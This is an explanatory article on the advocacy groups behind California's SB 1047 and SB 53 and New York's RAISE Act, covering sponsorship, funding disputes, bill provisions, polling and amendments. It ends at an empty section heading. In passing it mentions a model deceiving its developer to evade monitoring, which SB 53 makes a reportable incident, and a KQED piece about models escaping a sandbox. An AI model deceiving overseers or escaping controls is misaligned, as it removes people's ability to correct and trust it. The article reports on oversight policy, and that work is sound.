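# AI safety advocacy groups and the SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE bills

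## Who the groups are and what sponsoring a bill means

In 2024 and 2025 the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties backed by liability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill that relies on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the state rewrote it in 2026.

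California's legislative records list four advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 1047, SB 53 or both. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project work mainly on catastrophic risk. Encode grew out of a youth movement, and Economic Security California Action campaigns against concentrated economic power.

### Terms the bills share

The bills apply to frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models of their time, which the drafters defined mainly by the computing power used to train them. The Californian bills cover a model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Encode estimated that a model of that size would cost at least $100 million to develop, and noted that none was yet public.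 The threshold is convenient for a law because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but that number is only an indirect measure of danger. An early version of SB 1047 also covered models that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 53 covers only models above the threshold that are "foundation models", which learn from a broad data set, produce many kinds of output and adapt to a wide range of tasks.

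Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and train it further to remove its safeguards. Theft of the weights is therefore a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

Much of the argument over the three bills concerns the difference between regulating a developer's process and banning a harmful outcome. A process rule requires the developer to write down how it assesses and reduces danger, publish the document and follow it. An outcome rule forbids the danger itself, for instance by barring the release of a model that carries an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. A developer can satisfy a process rule by faithfully following a weak plan. An outcome rule doesn't excuse a developer for having good documentation, but it requires a court or regulator to decide what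 risk is unreasonable, often before anyone has seen the harm in question. SB 1047 combined the two approaches. SB 53 mostly regulates process, and Assembly staff wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

### What a sponsor does

California distinguishes between a bill's author and its sponsor, roles that many other places combine. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines the author as the legislator who introduces the bill, and the sponsor as the legislator, private individual or organisation that develops it and advocates its passage. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, authored both SB 1047 and SB 53.

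The sponsor's work starts long before there is a bill. According to *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (LeBov and Micheli, 2023), a guide for lobbyists, the sponsor researches the problem, drafts the language, writes a fact sheet, and sounds out committee staff, the Department of Finance and the governor's office. The sponsor also has to find a legislator willing to carry the bill, and may not get its first choice. Once the bill is in print, the sponsor gathers allies, supplies witnesses and negotiates amendments with opponents. LeBov and Micheli put little weight on the public hearing, where a witness has about two minutes and most committee members have already made up their minds. They give more weight to bargaining, including whether to ask for too much at the start to leave room for concessions, which they warn can backfire by making the bill a target. After a veto, the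 sponsor decides whether to try again, and major bills often take several years.

Outside groups often sponsor bills in Sacramento. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, examined California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of the bills legislators introduced, and more than 60% of those that became law, had an outside sponsor. Sponsored bills were also more likely to pass than otherwise similar bills without a sponsor, although this may be because groups are good at picking bills that can win.

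The sponsor label is also not always reliable. Staffers and lobbyists told the public broadcaster KQED that little stops anyone from concealing a sponsor's role. One senator counted a bill as sponsored only if an interest group controlled it throughout, including the amendments, and so left the label off a bill about airline taxes. The official lists for SB 1047 and SB 53 therefore show who took formal responsibility, but not everyone who helped shape the text.

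In New York, a bill's "sponsor" is a legislator. Every bill carries its sponsor's name under the rules in the New York State Senate's *Section 1. Introduction* (2014). A New York State Senate brochure explains that only legislators and standing committees can introduce bills, except for the governor's budget, though an interest group may have its own lawyers draft one. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Encode also worked on the bill as an outside supporter.

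### The four groups

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, a research and policy non-profit led by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for non-profits that can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, and it is not legally required to publish its donors. Cause IQ, which compiles non-profits' tax filings, dates its formation to July 2023. That year it had revenue of $718,870 and two employees, with Varun Krovi as paid director and Hendrycks as unpaid president. The Center's case for SB 1047 began with a 2023 statement, which the Center had organised, that placed the risk of human extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. It also cited a warning from METR, an independent testing organisation, that developers could no longer assume their next models would be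 incapable of causing catastrophe. On its website, the Action Fund describes its mission more in terms of national security, as keeping the United States ahead in AI while guarding against threats such as misuse.

Sneha Revanur is the founder and president of Encode, which was called Encode Justice in 2024 and Encode AI from 2025. After the veto, the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported SB 1047, described Encode as the work of teenagers who wanted young people to have a voice on AI and had built a movement of about a thousand members over four years. The policy operation is far smaller, with three people according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and head of state affairs, previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*.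 Encode's letter supporting SB 1047 dealt with testing before release, cybersecurity, limits on dangerous abilities and monitoring after release, none of which are concerns specific to young people. Encode's clearest public statement about its funding is its denial, during a dispute with OpenAI, that Elon Musk funds it.

Economic Security California Action, directed by Teri Olle, is the state affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit. It supported SB 1047 on market grounds, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things an AI company needs, and own businesses that compete with their own customers. The group wanted transparent prices, a ban on price discrimination and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research by universities and start-ups. Astral Codex Ten credits it with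 the idea of CalCompute and suggests that it made some kind of deal with the safety groups to combine their wish lists. That account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, but it is consistent with the text, which contains both sets of provisions. When Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) again gave CalCompute as much space as the safety rules.

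The Secure AI Project, the youngest of the four, develops and promotes policies to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. In February 2025, its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, wrote in *About Me* (2025) of having "recently founded" it. Beckstead, a philosopher by training, had previously been policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder, also represented the project publicly on SB 53, arguing in a press release from Encode AI (2025) that the bill would let the public see how developers keep their systems secure.

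| Bill | Outside groups listed as sponsors | Legislators who carried it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Economic Security California Action; Encode | Scott Wiener |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Economic Security California Action; Encode; Secure AI Project | Scott Wiener |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | None; the term applies only to legislators | Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores |

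The 2024 analysis names Economic Security California Action in its summary but the national organisation, Economic Security Project Action, in its list of supporters. Even so, the sponsors clearly changed between the two Californian bills. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) already listed the new trio in April 2025, and in September the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was missing even from the long list of registered supporters. Yet the fund says it supports protection for whistleblowers, a central part of SB 53. Calvin and Beckstead, who had worked at the fund or its sister organisation, still played a large part in the second campaign.

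### Who pays, and who benefits

Critics have accused the groups of speaking for a narrow circle of donors who want to slow AI down, and also of serving AI companies that want rules to keep competitors out.

The complaint about donors usually concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and counts preventing AI catastrophe among its main causes. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* recalled a debate in early 2024 about a "web" of effective altruists in Washington's AI security circles. Beckstead's career partly supports the complaint. According to an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Beckstead spent years making grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Beckstead then ran the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange's foundation,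 until its whole team resigned when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

However, a shared background is weaker evidence than a shared donor, and not every sponsor shares that background. Astral Codex Ten, writing from inside the AI safety camp, joked that Economic Security Project Action "isn't part of our conspiracy." The California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and Oakland Privacy, which have concerns of their own, also registered support for SB 53.

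The accusation that these groups serve AI companies is one of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 1047, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers. Others went further and called the bill a plot by those developers. Astral Codex Ten replied that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all opposed it. That rules out a plot by those three, but a rule can favour big firms even if they did not ask for it. The industry was also divided over SB 1047. Musk's company xAI supported the bill, and Anthropic came to favour it after changes to the text.

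Hendrycks was the most exposed on this point because he had advised xAI since 2023. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) lists his pay as a symbolic $1, with no equity. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also gave up about $20 million of equity in an AI company after opponents of SB 1047 called it a conflict of interest. Those steps removed the financial motive, but he was still connected with xAI.

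The sharpest dispute over independence came in 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed Encode as part of its litigation with Musk. OpenAI had some reason to look into Encode, which had filed a brief in the case backing some of Musk's arguments, according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #15*. OpenAI wanted documents on any part Musk had played in founding the group. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary described the aim as exposing conflicts of interest. Calvin responded that OpenAI could not believe in an organisation of people who "just, like, actually care about this." Encode refused to hand over any documents because, it said, Musk does not fund it. Calvin told Fortune that OpenAI had not replied.

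Jason Kwon of OpenAI defended the subpoenas as a search for ties to competitors and denied that the company had opposed SB 53, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The Midas Project, another small critic of OpenAI, had received a nearly identical demand. It covered the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, which is much more than OpenAI would need to identify its funders. Within OpenAI, Joshua Achiam publicly warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." The Decoder described the suspected link to Musk as unsubstantiated. Encode's denial answers OpenAI's accusation, but it rules out only one donor and doesn't identify the others.

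## SB 1047 in 2024: safety duties backed by liability

In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computation that would bring them under SB 1047. Wiener and the sponsors wanted duties in place before larger models arrived. The bill's text changed several times between its introduction in February and its passage at the end of August, so assessing a critic's or supporter's claims requires knowing which version they had in mind.

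### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to Newsom, covered a new model above the 10^26 threshold only if its training computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the thresholds for operations, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

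The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

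Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and switching off every copy under its control. And it would have had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol would have set out its safeguards, its testing procedure and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

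Before using a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. This would also have kept a company from using an untested model for internal work. The developer also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to it.

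Under the bill's strictest duty, its outcome rule, a developer could not release a covered model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

After a model's release, the bill required a senior executive to sign a yearly statement of compliance, which included an assessment of the risk that the protocol was not enough. The developer had to report a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, to the attorney general within 72 hours. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The June version would have barred developers from releasing a covered model without an auditor's certificate from 2028. Under the final bill, auditors would have reported failings but could not have held up a release.

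Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. It held even if the employer had broken no law, and even if the dangerous model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. Developers also had to give staff an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

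### How liability worked

The attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing in civil court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For later violations, the limit would have been 30%. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, about the minimum for the bill to cover a new model, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

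Those sums are small compared with the harms in question. Ten million dollars is 2% of the $500 million in damage a cyberattack had to cause to count as a critical harm. But the attorney general could also seek monetary damages, which grow with the harm, and punitive damages. The bill did not change people's existing rights to sue under other laws.

Wiener changed the basis of this liability in amendments announced on 15 August, which Nathan Calvin explained on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The main change to the standard of care replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Under the June version, a developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. Even a careful company might be unable to give that assurance about a technology it did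 not fully understand. Reasonable care, the usual test in negligence cases, means acting as a reasonable person would have in the same situation. Under the final text, courts were to consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks.

The amendments also limited penalties for violations that had not caused harm. Under the June version, the state could have fined a company for skipping its tests even if nothing went wrong. Calvin wrote that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. This is true of the 10% and 30% penalties in the final text, but a company that retaliated against a whistleblower could still have faced a separate penalty under the Labor Code.

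By contrast, the final bill made injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, more widely available by dropping the June version's requirement of harm or an imminent risk. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury, so they would still have been hard to get. Even so, a judge could have intervened before a disaster, though a company that broke the rules without causing harm or imminent danger would have escaped the large penalties.

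The same amendments dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have overseen developers, and the perjury penalty for false certifications. They also removed the requirement for uniform public prices, which had been part of Economic Security California Action's case for the bill.

### What the sponsors argued

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund based its case for the bill on catastrophic risk. Its letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the extinction statement, METR's warning, and new demonstrations of AI agents that wrote code and took hundreds of actions without human oversight. In public, the fund also stressed how little the bill required of companies, and Calvin called it "light-touch, common-sense legislation".

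The fund's president, Dan Hendrycks, also helped draft the bill, according to The American Prospect. Assembly staff relied on "the author and sponsors" to explain what one exemption was meant to do.

On 15 August, eight Democratic members of the House from California urged Newsom to veto the bill, and the former Speaker Nancy Pelosi came out against it the next day. Encode made its fullest argument in a reply, *Setting the Record Straight*, by Sunny Gandhi, then its vice president of political affairs. Gandhi found it surprising that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would obstruct a state, and pointed out that Congress could override California at any time by passing its own law.

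The members had argued that the science of testing was too immature for legal duties. Gandhi replied that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk, and that leading companies had already promised the White House they would do similar tests. He also denied that the bill would force developers to follow testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The final text supports this, since it only required developers to "consider" such guidance. He conceded that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes and misinformation, but said that Encode was working on present harms as well as the risks the bill addressed, and that the state needed laws for both.

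Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action supported the bill with an argument about corporate power, which does not depend on any forecast about catastrophe. When the Assembly passed the bill, she said it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. In her view, the bill would let the public decide how a critical technology benefits society. In a September press release from Economic Security California Action, she described regulation as putting the public interest ahead of "corporate greed".

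### What the polls measured

All three sponsors said the public was on their side. Their best-known figure came from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), a May poll of 800 likely voters, commissioned by the Action Fund. It found 77% support overall and 73% among Republicans. The pollsters described a proposal to make companies test the "next generation of most powerful AI systems" for safety before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the attorney general. The description included no costs or opposing arguments.

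A rival poll was worded much more strongly in the other direction. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28% support and 46% opposition among 1,005 likely voters in August. Respondents first read that the bill would create a new state agency, that it could make small start-ups pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive companies and jobs out of California. They read nothing in the bill's favour. The claim about a new agency was fair at the time, because the poll ended three days before Wiener announced he was dropping the Frontier Model Division. The claim about start-ups was misleading, since the bill applied only to companies that could spend very large sums on training. According to The American Prospect, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted the poll and defended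 the question as drawn from the bill's language. Olle called it "questionable at best and devious at worst."

The better evidence is *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, a September poll from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation. AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill. The poll gave respondents the supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the opponents' warning that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. It found 62% in support and 25% opposed. So a majority of Californians probably favoured the bill once they had heard both sides, though a smaller majority than the sponsors' figure suggested. Gandhi had told Congress that 77% of likely voters supported SB 1047, but those voters had been given a favourable summary of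 it.

### Objections and replies

One objection concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused a model. She argued that developers would then stop releasing open models, which would hurt smaller companies that relied on them. She also objected to requiring developers to build in "kill switches".

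Gandhi answered that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's own control, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for it. The final text supports both points, though the second also depends on the condition about the number of operations. Neither reply deals with cheap modifications. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted in June that 50 to 100 training examples could be enough to start changing a model's behaviour, and doubted that a developer could guarantee safety against every modification below the fine-tuning threshold.

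The August amendments reduced the problem but did not remove it. According to Calvin, a developer would not be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. The developer could still have been liable if the released model gave attackers something new. The bill would probably have discouraged open release of the most dangerous models, and it is hard to see how it could have prevented the harms it listed without discouraging it.

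Investors and trade groups said the bill would hurt start-ups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* rejected this claim, because perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false. The sponsors' main answer to the concern about start-ups was the $100 million threshold, which would have left nearly all of them with no duties of their own. Lofgren's point about start-ups that build on other companies' open models is harder to dismiss. Gandhi responded to the warning that companies would leave California by saying that the bill would cover anyone doing business in the state, wherever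 their headquarters were.

The complaint that the duties were vague had some support in the legislature. In April the California Senate Judiciary Committee called the language "arguably overly vague" and noted how often the bill relied on the word "reasonable". The committee was less persuaded by the industry's claim of a catch-22, in which developers had to certify that a model was safe before they could train it and find out. It replied that a developer who could not rule out danger could still train the model with safeguards in place. The Assembly committee later removed the provision.

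Calvin replied to the charge of vagueness that courts have long experience with reasonable care. That is true of familiar activities, but no court had decided what reasonable care means in training a frontier model, or how much risk of mass casualties is unreasonable. The timetable made this worse, because developers could have faced the large penalties for violations from January 2026, while the state had until January 2027 to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks.

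### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, leaving a veto by Governor Newsom as the opponents' last chance to stop it. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, to press for a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might hold back innovation that serves the public. Astral Codex Ten replied that nobody had asked for the bill to cover small models, and that opponents had demanded guarantees that it would not. It blamed the veto on Newsom's ties to wealthy technology investors, but gave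 no direct evidence that those ties decided the matter.

Newsom's description of the bill was accurate, however. Starting in 2027, state officials could have lowered the required number of operations but not the $100 million minimum, so the law would not have covered a cheap new model, however dangerous it was. That is a stronger reason to amend the threshold than to veto the bill, which left the largest models without any such duties.

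In a column after the veto, the journalist Garrison Lovely quoted Encode's Gandhi as calling the dispute "a moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street." While Newsom sought advice from a working group of experts, other supporters of the bill disagreed about what to do next. According to Astral Codex Ten, some warned the industry that the next bill would be harsher, and one asked whether the safety camp should ally with unions and actors. Encode had already recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the cause. Ball instead urged supporters to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency, and to look for one that both sides could accept.

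## SB 53 in 2025: disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started small, much as Ball had suggested. The first version, in early 2025, reused SB 1047's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and its plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. The bill had no rules on safety frameworks until July, and legislators weakened several of them before the final vote in September.

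### The working group and the July expansion

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June and described its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so the state would let them choose their safety measures, make them disclose those measures, and have others check. The report warned of what happens without disclosure by citing the tobacco industry, which had hidden its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

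The group also recommended incident reporting, independent evaluation and broad protection for whistleblowers. It pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so a whistleblower rule that covered only illegal acts would not protect an employee who reported the release. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that most of these recommendations resembled the bill Newsom had just vetoed. The exception was legal liability, which the report hardly discussed.

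Wiener announced the expanded bill on 9 July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their protocols. The audits would not start until 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee also wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, a capability that SB 1047 would have required.

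### The case for disclosure

The sponsors presented the July bill as a way to make companies keep their promises. Encode said it would write into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, and so "level the playing field". Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said a company might want this because, as models grow more powerful, a developer that spends time on safety and disclosure may fall behind one that doesn't.

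Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project had another reason. He told the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, that transparency rules were "evidence-generating policy" and that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be". On this view, disclosure comes first, and lawmakers then use the record of tests and incidents to see where they need stricter rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) also described the law's transparency measures as evidence-generating.

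The sponsors probably would not have chosen this approach without the veto. A year earlier, Encode and Economic Security California Action had backed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode had argued that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk. That argument fits poorly with a law meant to gather information first. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener said he had worked with the governor on a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign". In *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the Center for AI Safety called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" and thought Newsom was more likely to sign it because it required only transparency.

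Still, the sponsors may have believed what they said. SB 1047 had also required published protocols, so the sponsors who had backed it already wanted disclosure, and the Secure AI Project had not sponsored that bill. Because of the veto, the sponsors of SB 53 had to pursue disclosure on its own.

Economic Security California Action had less to give up, because the CalCompute cluster had survived. In the group's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025), Teri Olle said the cluster would open up research to people whom "Big Tech's gatekeeping" had locked out. That was optimistic, since the bill only set up a consortium to write a plan for CalCompute by January 2027, and even that depended on the legislature funding it.

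### The cuts before the vote

The bill changed twice in the two weeks before the vote. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which deliberates in secret, released a weaker version on 29 August, and amendments on 5 September made dozens more changes. The table compares the bill as it stood after the July hearing with the law Newsom signed.

| Provision | After the July hearing | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
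| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Yearly revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable whether or not it causes harm | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to property | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
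| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summary for the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | Attorney general decides | Legislature decides, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 |

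Only the last change made the bill stricter. At a hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had asked Wiener where the figure of 100 came from and said it seemed like a lot.

The change on model weights is the hardest to reconcile with the sponsors' case. Woodside himself warned that a theft of model weights could lead to catastrophe. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on existential risk, said a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. If a developer need not report the theft until someone is hurt, the state loses both the chance to act on the warning and the evidence that the law was supposed to generate. Dropping the audits also weakened "trust but verify", since the state would depend mainly on whistleblowers and incident reports to learn whether companies were keeping their promises.

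Nobody has taken responsibility for individual cuts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office said it was "unable to answer" questions about who had made which edits. When the Public Press later asked the Senate for records, it received letters to committees but no direct communication with Wiener or his staff. The industry clearly wanted a weaker bill. Apart from Gandhi's later defence of the whistleblower changes, the public record does not show which changes the sponsors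 accepted willingly and which they fought.

### What the law requires

The Assembly passed the final text by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

The main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained or begun training a model above the 10^26 threshold and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with its reasons.

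With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a basic report, with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers of any size may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain why. Unlike SB 1047, the law gives the attorney general no special right to see the full text.

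Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include the thefts and losses of control in the table, and harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

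The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. The penalty is for failing to publish, report or comply, not for causing deaths, so the San Francisco Public Press was mistaken to divide the maximum by 50 victims and calculate a penalty of $20,000 per life. Transformer suggested that the published frameworks might help people who sue over AI harms, because a court could use them to decide what reasonable care means in the industry.

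Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and might give the public false confidence. SB 53 has the same limitation. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, made that point in a September letter, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful models. The governor's own experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. But the groups also asked for lighter duties, including at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

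Outsiders cannot be sure which companies the law covers. The San Francisco Public Press counted five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, found that as of late January 2026 only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue thresholds.

### The dispute over whistleblowers

When Newsom signed the bill, Economic Security California Action welcomed it as the end of a "multi-year campaign". Some groups that had supported earlier drafts were less satisfied. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for oversight of surveillance and technology, said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, found the narrower protection "concerning".

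Gandhi defended it. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm that insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly. Encode wanted to protect the public, he said, but "we also take seriously the concerns of a lot of the frontier labs".

Gandhi overstated the risk that covering contractors would expose trade secrets. The law protects reports to the attorney general, to a federal authority or to certain people inside the company, but it does not expressly protect going to the press. It also exempts whistleblower reports to the attorney general from public records requests. Covering contractors would have let more people talk to the state in confidence without giving them a right to publish company secrets.

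Critics also understated the law's protections. The San Francisco Public Press reported that employees are protected only after harm occurs, or if they accurately predict a catastrophe. Rosenberg said they would need "a crystal ball". LawAI read the law more closely and found two levels of protection. Any employee can report a violation of the law, such as a misleading safety statement or a company's failure to follow its framework, even if no one has been hurt. Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" can also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, a much lower standard than proof.

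The whistleblower protections still have gaps. It is unclear which employees belong to that second group, and a risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, although a whistleblower can also sue for damages. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, were most concerned about outside evaluators, who lost their protection in the late amendments. These evaluators' careers don't depend on the company, and they may be the best judges of its models, but the company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them from warning a regulator.

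### OpenAI and the sponsors

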